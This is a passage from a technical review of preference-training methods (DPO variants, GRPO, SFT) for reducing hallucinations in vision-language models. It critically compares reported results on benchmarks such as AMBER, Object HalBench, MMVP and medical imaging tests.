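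Adding only the anchor to DPO lowered Bunny's MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 56% to 53%, or three answers out of 96. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 44.3% to 40.3%. The anchor helped more alongside the image contrast, where it lowered the MMHal-Bench rate from 48% to 42% and the Object HalBench rate from 34.3% to 27.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that keep down the probability of the rejected answer, or of the preferred answer paired with the altered image, without a clear benefit. They don't report how likely the preferred answers were with and without the anchor, so the improvement may not come from preventing displacement.

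A simpler remedy adds a likelihood term, −λ log p(y_w | m, q), which is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer with weight λ. The anchor's push fades as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training, but the likelihood term's push stays constant. Both terms act on every word of the preferred answer, including the opening that DPO neglects, so they also reinforce its style and any errors it contains.

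Razin and colleagues show mathematically how a likelihood term counters displacement, but choosing better pairs worked better in their experiments. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding the likelihood term. In vision-language models, HA-DPO already includes such a term, as does one of the methods compared on medical images.

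### More weight for the changed words

Neither remedy shows the model which word was wrong. RLHF-V's loss does so approximately, by giving extra weight to corrected passages. It also divides by the sum of the weights, which removes most of the incentive to change the answer's length.

Using a weighted average of the token log-probabilities also keeps the model learning from a pair after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. Suppose two 100-token descriptions differ in one token, the log-probability gap between them has widened by 10 nats, and half of that comes from the changed token. With β at 0.5, as in RLHF-V, ordinary DPO has a margin of 5 and a pair weight of 0.007. If the changed token counts five times as much as each of the others, the weighted average gives a margin of only 0.14 and a pair weight of 0.46.

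*CHiP* combines three losses on the text with an image contrast. The response-level loss is ordinary DPO, and the segment-level loss follows RLHF-V. A segment is any stretch of more than two tokens that occurs in the rejected answer but not in the preferred one. This rule catches the invented dog, but it would give "watching her closely" the same extra weight, because it detects changed text whether or not that text is false.

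The token-level loss measures how far the model's full distribution over next tokens has moved from the reference model's at each position. It treats the preferred and rejected answers differently, but contains no information about which token is false, so despite its name it doesn't supervise individual tokens.

Both models in the table trained on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

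| Model and training | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.1 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| with DPO | 11.0 | 38.9 | 61.0 |
| with CHiP | 4.9 | 24.5 | 57.8 |
| Muffin-13B | 21.5 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| with DPO | 13.1 | 26.5 | 46.9 |
| with CHiP | 6.2 | 17.6 | 45.3 |

LLaVA correctly mentions about 5% fewer objects when trained with CHiP than with ordinary DPO. If it had also mentioned 5% fewer false objects, and errors were independent, its AMBER hallucination rate would have fallen from 38.9% to about 37%. The rate fell to 24.5%, so most of the drop has a cause other than mentioning fewer objects.

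It is less clear how much of this comes from the finer text losses. On Object HalBench, adding the segment and token losses to DPO without the image contrast lowered LLaVA's rate from 11.0% to 9.2%, a difference of five or six responses out of 300. Adding only the image contrast lowered it to 9.8%. The full combination lowered it to 4.9%, a larger drop than the two separate drops added together. Removing the segment loss from the full method raised the rate to 8.6%, while removing the token loss raised it only to 6.1%. The developers chose the weight of the segment loss by its results on AMBER, so the AMBER figures are probably slightly too favourable.

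RLHF-V's published model, also based on Muffin, hallucinated in 25.1% of its AMBER responses, with a coverage of 46.1%. These figures are very close to those in the table for Muffin with ordinary DPO. RLHF-V used fewer pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted loss, but it doesn't suggest that the loss gives a large advantage on this benchmark.

### Ranking descriptions by their objects

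*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHAIR-DPO, which uses object-level information to choose the training pairs and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and an object detector lists what is in the image. The answer with the lower object-level CHAIR score becomes the preferred one.

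The ranking shares CHAIR's limits. It misses invented objects outside COCO's categories and gives no credit for coverage, so a description with two real objects and no invented ones ranks above one with eleven real objects and a single invented one.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show what it costs to lower β. The middle columns again give percentages of responses with a hallucination.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
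|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 20.1 | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 47.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 46.6 |

Each reduction in β removes more hallucinations, but also more mentions of real objects. Object HalBench improves fastest, possibly because it counts errors in nearly the same way as the training signal. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the hallucination rate by more than half on Object HalBench but by only a fifth on AMBER.

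Compagnoni and colleagues discard pairs whose CHAIR scores are equal, which removes almost 90% of the data and makes training much faster. They also credit the filter with better results. With β at 0.2, it lowered the AMBER rate from 17.2% to 14.7%, but it also lowered coverage from 48.4% to 46.6%. The unfiltered model with β at 0.2 has almost the same two scores as the filtered model with β at 0.5. On AMBER, the filter seems mainly to trade coverage for a lower rate, as lowering β does.

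For LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer model, the method reduced the AMBER rate from 38.4% to 14.2% at the lowest β, but coverage also fell from 53.2% to 49.7%. Most of the model's scores on general benchmarks fell too. For example, its score on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, fell from 39.4% to 36.8%.

### Penalising severe errors more

CHAIR gives every false object the same weight. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues propose that DPO should concentrate on severe hallucinations. Their method, HD-DPO, scores each hallucination before training.

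GPT-4V finds and corrects the false sentences in the model's description and sorts the errors into six types, such as objects, attributes and positions. The researchers ask the model being trained whether each false sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model identifies the error, 1 if it does so only when given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. They multiply this score by 1 if the sentence has one type of error, adding 0.5 to the multiplier for each further type, and then by 1.2 if an object is wrong. If the model still fails to identify the dog as an error, for example, the score is 1.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 1.8.

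A pair's severity s is the average score of its false sentences, weighted by their length. It enters the loss as a multiplier on the rejected answer:

L = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q) ] − s · β log[ p(y_l | m, q) / p_ref(y_l | m, q) ] )

This penalises the whole description more heavily, including the true sentence about the woman and the cake. The shared opening also no longer cancels out of the margin. With s at 1.8, if the opening becomes 0.5 nats less likely in both descriptions, it contributes −0.05 to the margin through the preferred answer and +0.09 through the rejected one, a net increase of 0.04. The model can lower its loss by making a true statement less likely. Severe errors, which should get the most careful treatment, carry the greatest risk of likelihood displacement. An anchor or likelihood term would counteract this, but HD-DPO has neither.

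During training, an object detector finds the image regions that the corrected sentences describe, and HD-DPO also multiplies those regions' visual vectors by the severity score s. Xu and colleagues intend this to amplify the important regions, but it weakens them when s is below 1, as it is for mild errors.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 images and added the parts of the method one at a time. "Descriptions" in the table is the response-level CHAIR rate, and both columns are percentages.

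| Training | Descriptions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 58 |
| DPO, random images | 6.1 | 51 |
| DPO, images that tend to cause errors | 5.6 | 49 |
| with severity in the loss | 4.5 | 44 |
| with severity in the loss and image | 4.1 | 41 |

Ordinary DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement on descriptions. The severity weights help more on MMHal-Bench, where the change to the loss removes about five hallucinated answers and the change to the image removes about three. The lack of coverage scores matters because such a large fall in hallucinated descriptions could easily come with shorter descriptions.

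Xu and colleagues also trained separate models on 1,000 examples of each type of error. Training on object errors reduced the description rate most, from 47.3% to 36.7%, while training on action errors reduced it only to 43.0%. Since CHAIR counts only objects, this doesn't show that object errors are the most useful for visual faithfulness in general.

### More weight for what the model overlooks

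Other methods get their weights from the model itself. V-DPO and TPO, for example, emphasise words whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that a model in training can't reliably identify what is important in a picture. If a word's probability depends strongly on the image, the model can already use that visual information, so giving the word more weight reinforces an existing ability and neglects the details the model misses.

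UE-DPO compares the model's scores for each word with the clear image and with a noised copy. Suppose a preferred description mentions ships in the background. With the clear image, "ships" scores 4.0 and "buildings" 6.0. With the noised image, "ships" scores 3.8 and "buildings" is the top prediction. The score for "ships" changes by only 0.2, so its visual sensitivity is low. Its uncertainty is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0, because even with the clear image the model scores "buildings", the top prediction from the noised image, above "ships".

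UE-DPO gives more weight to words in the preferred answer that have low sensitivity and high uncertainty. In the rejected answer, it reduces the penalty on words with high sensitivity and high uncertainty, to protect the visual abilities the model has already learned. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the adjustment is at most 30% in either direction and applies to the 40% of words with the lowest or highest sensitivity.

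The uncertainty measure still comes from the model being trained. In the preferred answer, it compares the model's guess with a reliable word, but the rejected answer has no reliable word to compare against. If a dark bag looks like a dog, the word "dog" may depend strongly on the image, and UE-DPO could then protect the mistake it should correct.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V pairs with UE-DPO instead of ordinary DPO reduced its hallucination rate from 22.9% to 17.4% on AMBER and from 60% to 48% on MMHal-Bench. With RLAIF-V pairs, the reductions were much smaller, from 13.4% to 12.5% and from 38% to 37%. The extra weight on preferred words produced almost all of the improvement on RLHF-V pairs, giving rates of 17.1% and 50% when used alone.

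The way a shared opening cancels out suggests another explanation for this pattern. UE-DPO can give a word that appears in both answers a weight above 1 in the preferred answer or below 1 in the rejected one. The two effects on that word then no longer cancel, and training makes it more likely overall. UE-DPO would then work partly like a likelihood term. The effect should be larger on RLHF-V, whose corrected answers share long passages with the originals, than on RLAIF-V, whose answers are sampled separately. A run that spread the same extra weight evenly over the preferred answer would show how much it matters which words get the weight.

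UE-DPO's lead over the methods its paper criticises also varies. On MMHal-Bench, TPO, trained on the same pairs, has a published rate of 51% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 48% for UE-DPO, and the 13B versions differ by one answer. V-DPO's published AMBER rate of 27.3% is much higher than UE-DPO's, but it is also higher than Zhang and colleagues' own result for ordinary DPO, so differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap.

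Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage, but results on AMBER's yes-or-no questions give some indication of what the model loses. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and to 85.1% with UE-DPO, while its F1 score for questions about things that aren't there rose from 86.0% to 89.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to greater caution, because the model answers "yes" less often even when "yes" is right.

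In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the highlighted words are "other people". The people are in the photograph, but they are tiny and far away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's perception may limit what training can achieve with such small objects. If the visual tokens don't contain enough detail to reveal the people, putting more weight on those words can only teach the model to guess that they are there.

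## What preference training does to the vision encoder

Training can also improve the visual tokens, but only if it updates the vision encoder or the connecting module. Many studies of hallucination keep the encoder frozen, or train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a model's fixed weights. A frozen encoder produces the same vectors before and after DPO, so any improvement comes from how the rest of the model uses them. Zhang and colleagues designed P²-DPO to improve that use.

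Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, trained every part of the model and then tested the encoder separately. Although the title refers to reinforcement learning, most of the experiments use DPO on a fixed set of pairs. They found that the encoder was better after DPO than after SFT. They don't report how the models scored before either kind of training, so part of DPO's lead may come from SFT making the encoder worse.

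### The same pairs with two losses

The models combine a SigLIP2 encoder with a Qwen2.5 language model. Song and colleagues tried four sizes of each, from 86 million to one billion parameters for the encoder and from 0.5 to 7 billion for the language model. They first trained each model on 3.2 million ordinary instruction examples. Then they drew 20,000 preference pairs and trained one copy with DPO on the full pairs and another with SFT on the same images, prompts and preferred answers, without the rejected answers.

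The comparison covered 16 benchmarks in four groups. With the 3-billion-parameter language model and SigLIP2-L/16, the second-smallest encoder, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on questions about text and charts. Its lead was 2.4 points on vision-centred questions, which test skills such as counting and judging position and distance, and only 0.3 points on questions that depend mostly on knowledge of science or mathematics.

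Most of these leads come from a few benchmarks. The difference was 10.3 points on ChartQA and between 1.8 and 2.7 points on the other three text-and-chart benchmarks. On MMVP, DPO scored 48.7% and SFT 43.3%. MMVP has 150 pairs of images that CLIP distinguishes poorly, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so the gap is eight pairs.

Song and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the 1.5-billion-parameter language model. DPO on 3,000 examples scored 60.4 on average, higher than SFT on 40,000 (59.5). They interpret this as evidence that DPO uses data efficiently. But with 256 examples per update, 3,000 examples allow only about 12 updates, and increasing the examples to 40,000 raised DPO's score by only 0.9 points. The model may have been close to 60 before DPO.

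SFT on the same 3,000 examples scored 56.4. On CV-Bench's depth and distance questions, it scored 41.7%, below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two options. A score below chance probably means the model had stopped answering in the form the benchmark expects. With 40,000 examples, SFT scored 59.1% on these questions.

The results on MMLU, a knowledge test, support the same conclusion. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after SFT. Better vision can't explain this 12-point lead, because the test has no images. Song and colleagues suggest that MMLU's subjects overlap with those of the training data, but both versions trained on the same questions. SFT may have harmed the language model more than DPO did, which would also lower the SFT version's scores on questions about images.

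### What the preference pairs contain

Song and colleagues took the 20,000 pairs from a later release of MMPR, a dataset that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* along with a training method called mixed preference optimisation (MPO). The first release has about 750,000 pairs for questions without a clear right answer. Models from the InternVL2 family wrote the preferred answers. To produce each rejected answer, the models took the first half of the preferred answer and completed it without the image.

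The other 2.5 million pairs are for questions with a known solution. The models answered each question several times, and each pair has one answer that reaches the right solution and one that doesn't.

As with the negatives in BDHS, some of the blind completions will happen to be true. The dataset also draws on ChartQA, DocVQA and TextVQA, three of the four text-and-chart benchmarks in Song and colleagues' tests. SFT and DPO therefore both trained the model on kinds of question that appear in the tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how either method would do on unfamiliar ones.

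The preferred answers are long, averaging 211 tokens in the blindly completed pairs and 300 in the others, while many benchmarks expect a single word or letter. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of these answers. DPO compares each preferred answer with a rejected one, so much of the style they share cancels out.

Song and colleagues checked whether this had favoured DPO by drawing new sets of 20,000 pairs with shorter preferred answers. The table gives the scores for the 3-billion-parameter language model, this time with SigLIP2-So/16, an encoder with 400 million parameters.

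| Preferred answers | Text and charts, SFT | Text and charts, DPO | Vision-centred, SFT | Vision-centred, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 62.7 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Under 60 words, no marked reasoning | 63.8 | 64.1 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Under 30 words | 64.0 | 64.1 | 59.4 | 61.6 |

With short answers, DPO's lead on text and charts nearly disappeared. SFT's ChartQA score rose from 58.5% to 65.7%, so the long answers had evidently been lowering it. DPO's lead on vision-centred questions stayed at about two points, so it is more convincing evidence of a visual improvement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though, that lead also shrank, from 2.9 points to 1.3.

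Longer answers had the opposite effect. When 80% of the training examples had long answers or special reasoning markers, SFT's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's stayed stable. The gap between the two on vision-centred questions grew to 17.9 points. The SFT model had probably learned a way of answering that didn't suit the tests, since wordier answers are unlikely to have made the encoder so much worse.

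DPO can also get worse with more of this data. In another series of runs, its average rose to 61.4 with 60,000 pairs but fell to 54.7 with 150,000, and its score on text and charts dropped from 64.0 to 50.1. Song and colleagues kept all the other settings fixed and think a different learning rate might prevent the decline. Wang, Chen and colleagues had seen a similar problem in models trained with DPO alone on large preference datasets, which began to repeat themselves and stopped giving sensible reasons. MPO therefore adds SFT on the preferred answer and a loss computed on each answer separately. With 20,000 pairs, it scored half a point higher than DPO.

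### Testing the encoder without the language model

A benchmark score reflects the whole model, including how it tends to answer. To test the encoder without the language model, Song and colleagues detached it together with the connecting module, froze both, and trained a simple classifier to identify the category of each ImageNet photograph from the vectors they produced. The classifier is called a linear probe because it can only compute weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Since the language model isn't involved, a greater reluctance to name objects can't affect the result.

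After training with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, SigLIP2-L/16 reached 48.5% with SFT and 50.5% with DPO. For SigLIP2-So/16 with the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 1.8 points higher than SFT. Increasing the language model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made a larger difference, raising a DPO-trained encoder's score by 4.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a larger language model gives the encoder a more informative training signal.

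A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can predict an image's category from the encoder's vectors, but a language model can extract information from them that a weighted sum would miss. Classifying ImageNet categories also barely tests whether the vectors encode colours, numbers or positions, which many hallucinations involve.

The segmentation test measures how well the encoder captures where things are in an image. The researchers attached a small two-layer network to the frozen encoder and trained it to label what each patch of a photograph shows. DPO beat SFT with all six encoders. The margin was 1.1 points for a version of CLIP and 0.7 for SigLIP2-L/16.

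These leads are small and could again reflect damage from SFT. However, as the number of training examples grew from 3,000 to 40,000, the ImageNet score improved with DPO but not with SFT, which suggests that DPO improves the encoder rather than just preserving it.

Song and colleagues also mapped which visual tokens received the strongest training signal, measured by the size of the loss's gradient at each token. In one example, the question is whether there are curtains on the window. Both answers say yes, but one calls the curtains floral and the other calls them white. DPO's signal was concentrated on the part of the photograph relevant to the question, while SFT's was more scattered.

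We would expect this because the opening shared by the chosen and rejected responses cancels in the DPO loss, while SFT still trains on it. When the prompt asked for a description of the whole photograph, DPO and SFT produced similar maps, with gradients spread across the image. How focused the gradients are therefore depends on the training pair, and a strong gradient in the right region doesn't guarantee that the encoder improves there.

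### Moving the encoder to a new model

If DPO really produces better visual vectors, another language model should benefit from them too. Song and colleagues tested this with a recipe they call PIVOT (preference-instructed vision optimisation):

1. Attach an existing encoder to Qwen2.5-1.5B and train the whole model on about three million instruction examples.
2. Continue with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs.
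3. Detach the encoder, freeze it and connect it to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.
4. Train the new connecting module and language model on ordinary instruction data.

The new language model was never trained on preference pairs, so it can't have learned to deny things from them. The table gives the average score over the same 16 benchmarks. In the SFT column, the second step used SFT instead of DPO.

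| Encoder | Untreated | SFT | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-So | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2-So | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2-g | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

DPO's advantage over SFT is 1.0 to 1.3 points, the best evidence in the paper that preference training improves the encoder in a way a language model can use. But more than half of each total gain comes from training the encoder with a language model, which the SFT version does too.

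SigLIP2-So with PIVOT scores higher than the untreated SigLIP2-g, which has 2.5 times as many parameters, but SigLIP2-g reaches 55.4 after SFT, almost the same as the smaller encoder with PIVOT. PIVOT took 18 hours on eight H100 processors, less than 1% of the computation for ordinary vision pretraining, though it starts from an encoder that is already pretrained.

Results with a frozen encoder may overstate PIVOT's usefulness in practice, because developers who train the encoder would gain much less. When Song and colleagues trained all the new model's parameters, SigLIP2-So scored 54.5 without PIVOT and 55.2 with it, a gain of 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 when the encoder was frozen.

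It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoder alone. Song and colleagues found that PIVOT worked best when they also kept the first layer of the old connecting module. The scores they report for a PIVOT encoder without that layer are identical to the untreated encoder's scores in their main results, with the columns in a different order. The row is probably a mislabelled baseline. If the label is right, the PIVOT encoder brought no gain without that layer.

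None of the 16 benchmarks measures hallucination directly. Song and colleagues tested for it separately, but with the original DPO-trained models instead of the new ones. On POPE, the version with the 0.5-billion-parameter language model had a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 82.1% after DPO, compared with 89.7% and 79.6% after SFT. Greater caution can't explain this result, because it would have lowered recall. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised precision but slightly lowered recall, and F1 barely changed.

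The larger model did improve on NaturalBench, which combines images and questions so that a model can't do well by relying on the text. It answered every question correctly in 25.1% of groups after DPO and 16.5% after SFT.

### Comparisons with the untrained model

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, supply the baseline that Song and colleagues leave out, though for different training data. In their method, ViPSy, LLaVA-1.5-7B first describes an image several times. An image generator turns each description into a new picture, and a larger vision-language model lists the objects that the new pictures share with the original. LLaVA then writes eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and the larger model picks the best and the worst as a preference pair. DPO trains LLaVA on these pairs without the hint.

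Nam and Jeong let DPO update the encoder and compared the result with the original. On an ImageNet linear probe with eight labelled photographs per category, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. The gain was 0.7 points with two photographs and 0.4 with four. The segmentation score rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. These results suggest that DPO can slightly improve an encoder, and not just harm it less than SFT does. But Nam and Jeong didn't train a version with SFT on the preferred descriptions, so their work doesn't replicate Song and colleagues' comparison.

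Their results for whole models show that hallucination and visual ability can be only loosely connected. All the models in the table are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucination, and the last two give accuracy.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 36.8 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
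| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 13.6 | 24.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

SENTINEL removed about nine-tenths of the hallucinated responses on Object HalBench, but its CV-Bench score did not change and it gained only two image pairs on MMVP. The model became much more careful in its descriptions but not noticeably better at answering visual questions. RLAIF-V reduced hallucination by almost as much, while its CV-Bench score fell by nearly 20 points. Some of that fall may come from answers in an unexpected format, but a low hallucination rate doesn't imply better vision.

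ViPSy improved on all four measures. Its 31% relative gain on MMVP amounts to only 11 of the 150 image pairs. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, ViPSy and SENTINEL both raised the MMVP score from 32.0% to 35.3%. The hints may explain why LLaVA learns more about the image from ViPSy's pairs, although the larger model that wrote them also added visual knowledge that LLaVA lacked.

Other work suggests caution in updating the encoder. *CoVFT* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning it within LLaVA-1.5 and finds that existing methods give unstable gains across 12 benchmarks. Its own method does better, giving a 7-billion-parameter model a higher average score than a 13-billion-parameter model with a frozen encoder. These experiments use ordinary instruction training instead of DPO. Still, Song and colleagues' main comparison uses only one training framework, one family of language models and one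 source of preference pairs, and they acknowledge that the data may favour DPO. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare DPO with SFT on medical images in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*.

### Online reinforcement learning for perception

Some visual questions have answers that a program can check, which makes online reinforcement learning possible without a model as judge. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The method then calculates how much better or worse than the rest of the group it was:

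A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose we ask the model eight times how many cups are on a table, and it answers correctly twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A_i is 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong, the rewards are equal, so every A_i is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. DPO can still use such a prompt if the right answer comes from another source.

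The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reports that the reward in this kind of training often comes from an exact match with a known answer or from the overlap between a predicted box and the labelled one. Free descriptions have no such simple test, so GRPO suits counting and locating objects better than writing long descriptions, unless a judge model scores the descriptions.

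Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO and, separately, with SFT. The GRPO model's average benchmark score was 65.9, against 62.8 for the SFT model. Its vision encoder also scored 1.9 points higher on the ImageNet probe and 1.8 points higher on segmentation. On individual benchmarks, the GRPO model led by 8.1 points on RealWorldQA but trailed by one point on MMVP.

The training code was built for locating objects with boxes, yet GRPO scored 7.5 points higher than SFT on ChartQA. Practice at drawing boxes is unlikely to teach a model to read charts, so GRPO probably preserved an ability that SFT weakened. GRPO learns from the model's own answers, so it puts less pressure on the model to adopt a new style.

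This experiment doesn't show whether GRPO is better than DPO for perception. GRPO's lead over SFT was larger than DPO's in most of the DPO experiments, but the model, data and training length all differed. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and prompts, use the same checkable answers to decide which responses are better, and report the score before training.

Song and colleagues also compared SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using LLaVA-RLHF, a published model trained with PPO. LLaVA-RLHF scored 3.2 points higher than SFT on text and charts and 1.3 points higher on vision-centred questions. Yet they list its encoder as frozen in their survey of training code. The pattern that first led them to examine the encoder can therefore appear when the encoder hasn't changed.

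## Medical images: nine variants against supervised fine-tuning

Song and colleagues found that models did better on general benchmarks after DPO than after SFT, but this advantage nearly disappears on medical images. Kim and colleagues trained two medical vision-language models with SFT and with nine variants of DPO. Every variant improved the models' answers to questions, but SFT improved them about as much. On captions and radiology reports, the same variant could help with one task and harm the other. DPO has worked better on the narrower problem of stopping chest X-ray reports from referring to earlier examinations that the model never saw.

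### Nine ways to make a pair

The two models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each have a language model of about seven billion parameters and had already been trained extensively on medical data. Kim and colleagues took 10,000 instructions with answers from each model's own training data. SFT trained the model on these answers again, and most DPO variants used them as the preferred answers. Since the models had seen the answers before, DPO shouldn't have the difficulty with very unlikely answers that Yang and colleagues described.

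| Variant | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Hallu | Reference answer | Faulty version from GPT-4o |
| Text-Noise | Reference answer | The model's own answer to a noised image |
| IRPO | The model's own answer closest to the reference | The model's own answer furthest from it |
| Image-Noise | Reference answer, original image | Same answer, noised image |
| Image-ROI | Reference answer, original image | Same answer, noise over the likely disease region |
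| mDPO | Reference answer, original image | The model's answer to a cropped image, and the reference answer with that crop |
| MMedPO | Reference answer, original image | GPT-4o's faulty answer, noise over the likely disease region |

The remaining two variants add a likelihood term, which IRPO already includes, to Text-Hallu and Text-Noise. IRPO picks its pair from 20 answers by how many word sequences they share with the reference, so its ranking depends more on whether an answer is worded like the reference than on whether it is true.

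The tests consist of 8,231 questions about radiology and pathology images, 164 captions from a medical exam question bank, and 1,031 chest X-ray reports. For captions and reports, a language model splits the reference text into individual statements. GPT-4o then judges whether the trained model's text supports, partly supports, contradicts or doesn't address each one. Completeness is the share of statements supported, with half credit for partial support, and contradiction is the share contradicted.

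Neither score is a hallucination rate. If a model invents a rib fracture and the reference doesn't mention the ribs, neither score changes.

### Questions, captions and reports

The table gives accuracy on questions and completeness on captions and reports, all in percent.

| Training | LLaVA-Med, questions | LLaVA-Med, captions | LLaVA-Med, reports | Huatuo, questions | Huatuo, captions | Huatuo, reports |
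|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| Text-Hallu | 41.3 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Text-Hallu, likelihood term | 42.0 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 51.7 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Text-Noise | 39.0 | 9.8 | 17.7 | 51.1 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| Text-Noise, likelihood term | 40.6 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 52.4 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 52.7 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
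| Image-Noise | 40.0 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 49.6 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| Image-ROI | 41.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 52.4 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 50.9 | 23.0 | 21.5 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 21.5 | 22.1 |

The variants gained between 0.3 and 4.1 points on question answering, while SFT gained 2.3 points with LLaVA-Med and 2.8 with HuatuoGPT-Vision. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. mDPO came second among the variants on LLaVA-Med but second to last on HuatuoGPT-Vision, so a variant's rank on one model does little to predict its rank on another.

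Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit may come from additional training of any kind. But more training with DPO can also hurt. When they made four passes through the data instead of their usual three, all nine DPO versions of LLaVA-Med scored below the untrained model, while the SFT version's score held steady. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such collapse.

The choice of settings may also have affected the ranking. The published learning-rate search covers only SFT and one DPO variant, Text-Hallu with the likelihood term. That variant then had the best LLaVA-Med score on questions, but others might have done better with settings of their own.

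Text-Hallu raised LLaVA-Med's completeness by 3.11 points on captions but lowered it by 4.81 on reports. The reference answers are a more likely cause of the drop than GPT-4o's errors in the rejected answers, because SFT used no rejected answers and still lost 4.87 points on reports. LLaVA-Med may have learned from the reference answers to respond in a way that suits reports poorly, for instance by leaving out routine findings.

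A lower contradiction score can be equally ambiguous. Image-Noise cut LLaVA-Med's contradiction score on captions from 19.6% to 9.4%, but completeness also fell, from 9.1% to 8.2%, so the model may have made fewer statements that the reference could contradict. With only 164 captions, many of the smaller differences are not meaningful, and Kim and colleagues say that changes often fell within the variation between runs.

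### Why MMedPO looked better in its own tests

MMedPO is the only one of the nine variants designed for medicine, but in this comparison it does no better than SFT on questions. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reported average relative gains over the best earlier method of 14.2% on questions and 51.7% on reports.

The model first writes several answers. GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most with the reference, or writes a faulty answer if none is bad enough. A detection tool called MedKLIP marks image regions that may show disease, and the method covers them with noise. Each pair also gets a weight based on a score. For a faulty answer, several medical language models exchange assessments of its clinical relevance until they agree on a score. For a noised image, the score is the detection tool's confidence. The method rescales the scores to weights between 0.75 and 1.25, so no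 pair counts more than about 1.7 times as much as another.

Zhu and colleagues built their pairs from the training portions of the four datasets they tested on. Kim and colleagues used general medical instructions, so their version of MMedPO had less chance to learn what a particular dataset's answers look like.

For reports, a model can get nearly all of MMedPO's improvement by learning how the hospital's reports usually read, without any preferences. Zhu and colleagues scored reports by word overlap with the reference, which barely distinguishes "there is a pneumothorax" from "there is no pneumothorax". On IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, MMedPO raised one of these scores, ROUGE-L, from 10.3 to 29.5. SFT alone reached 28.9, and SFT followed by MMedPO reached 30.1.

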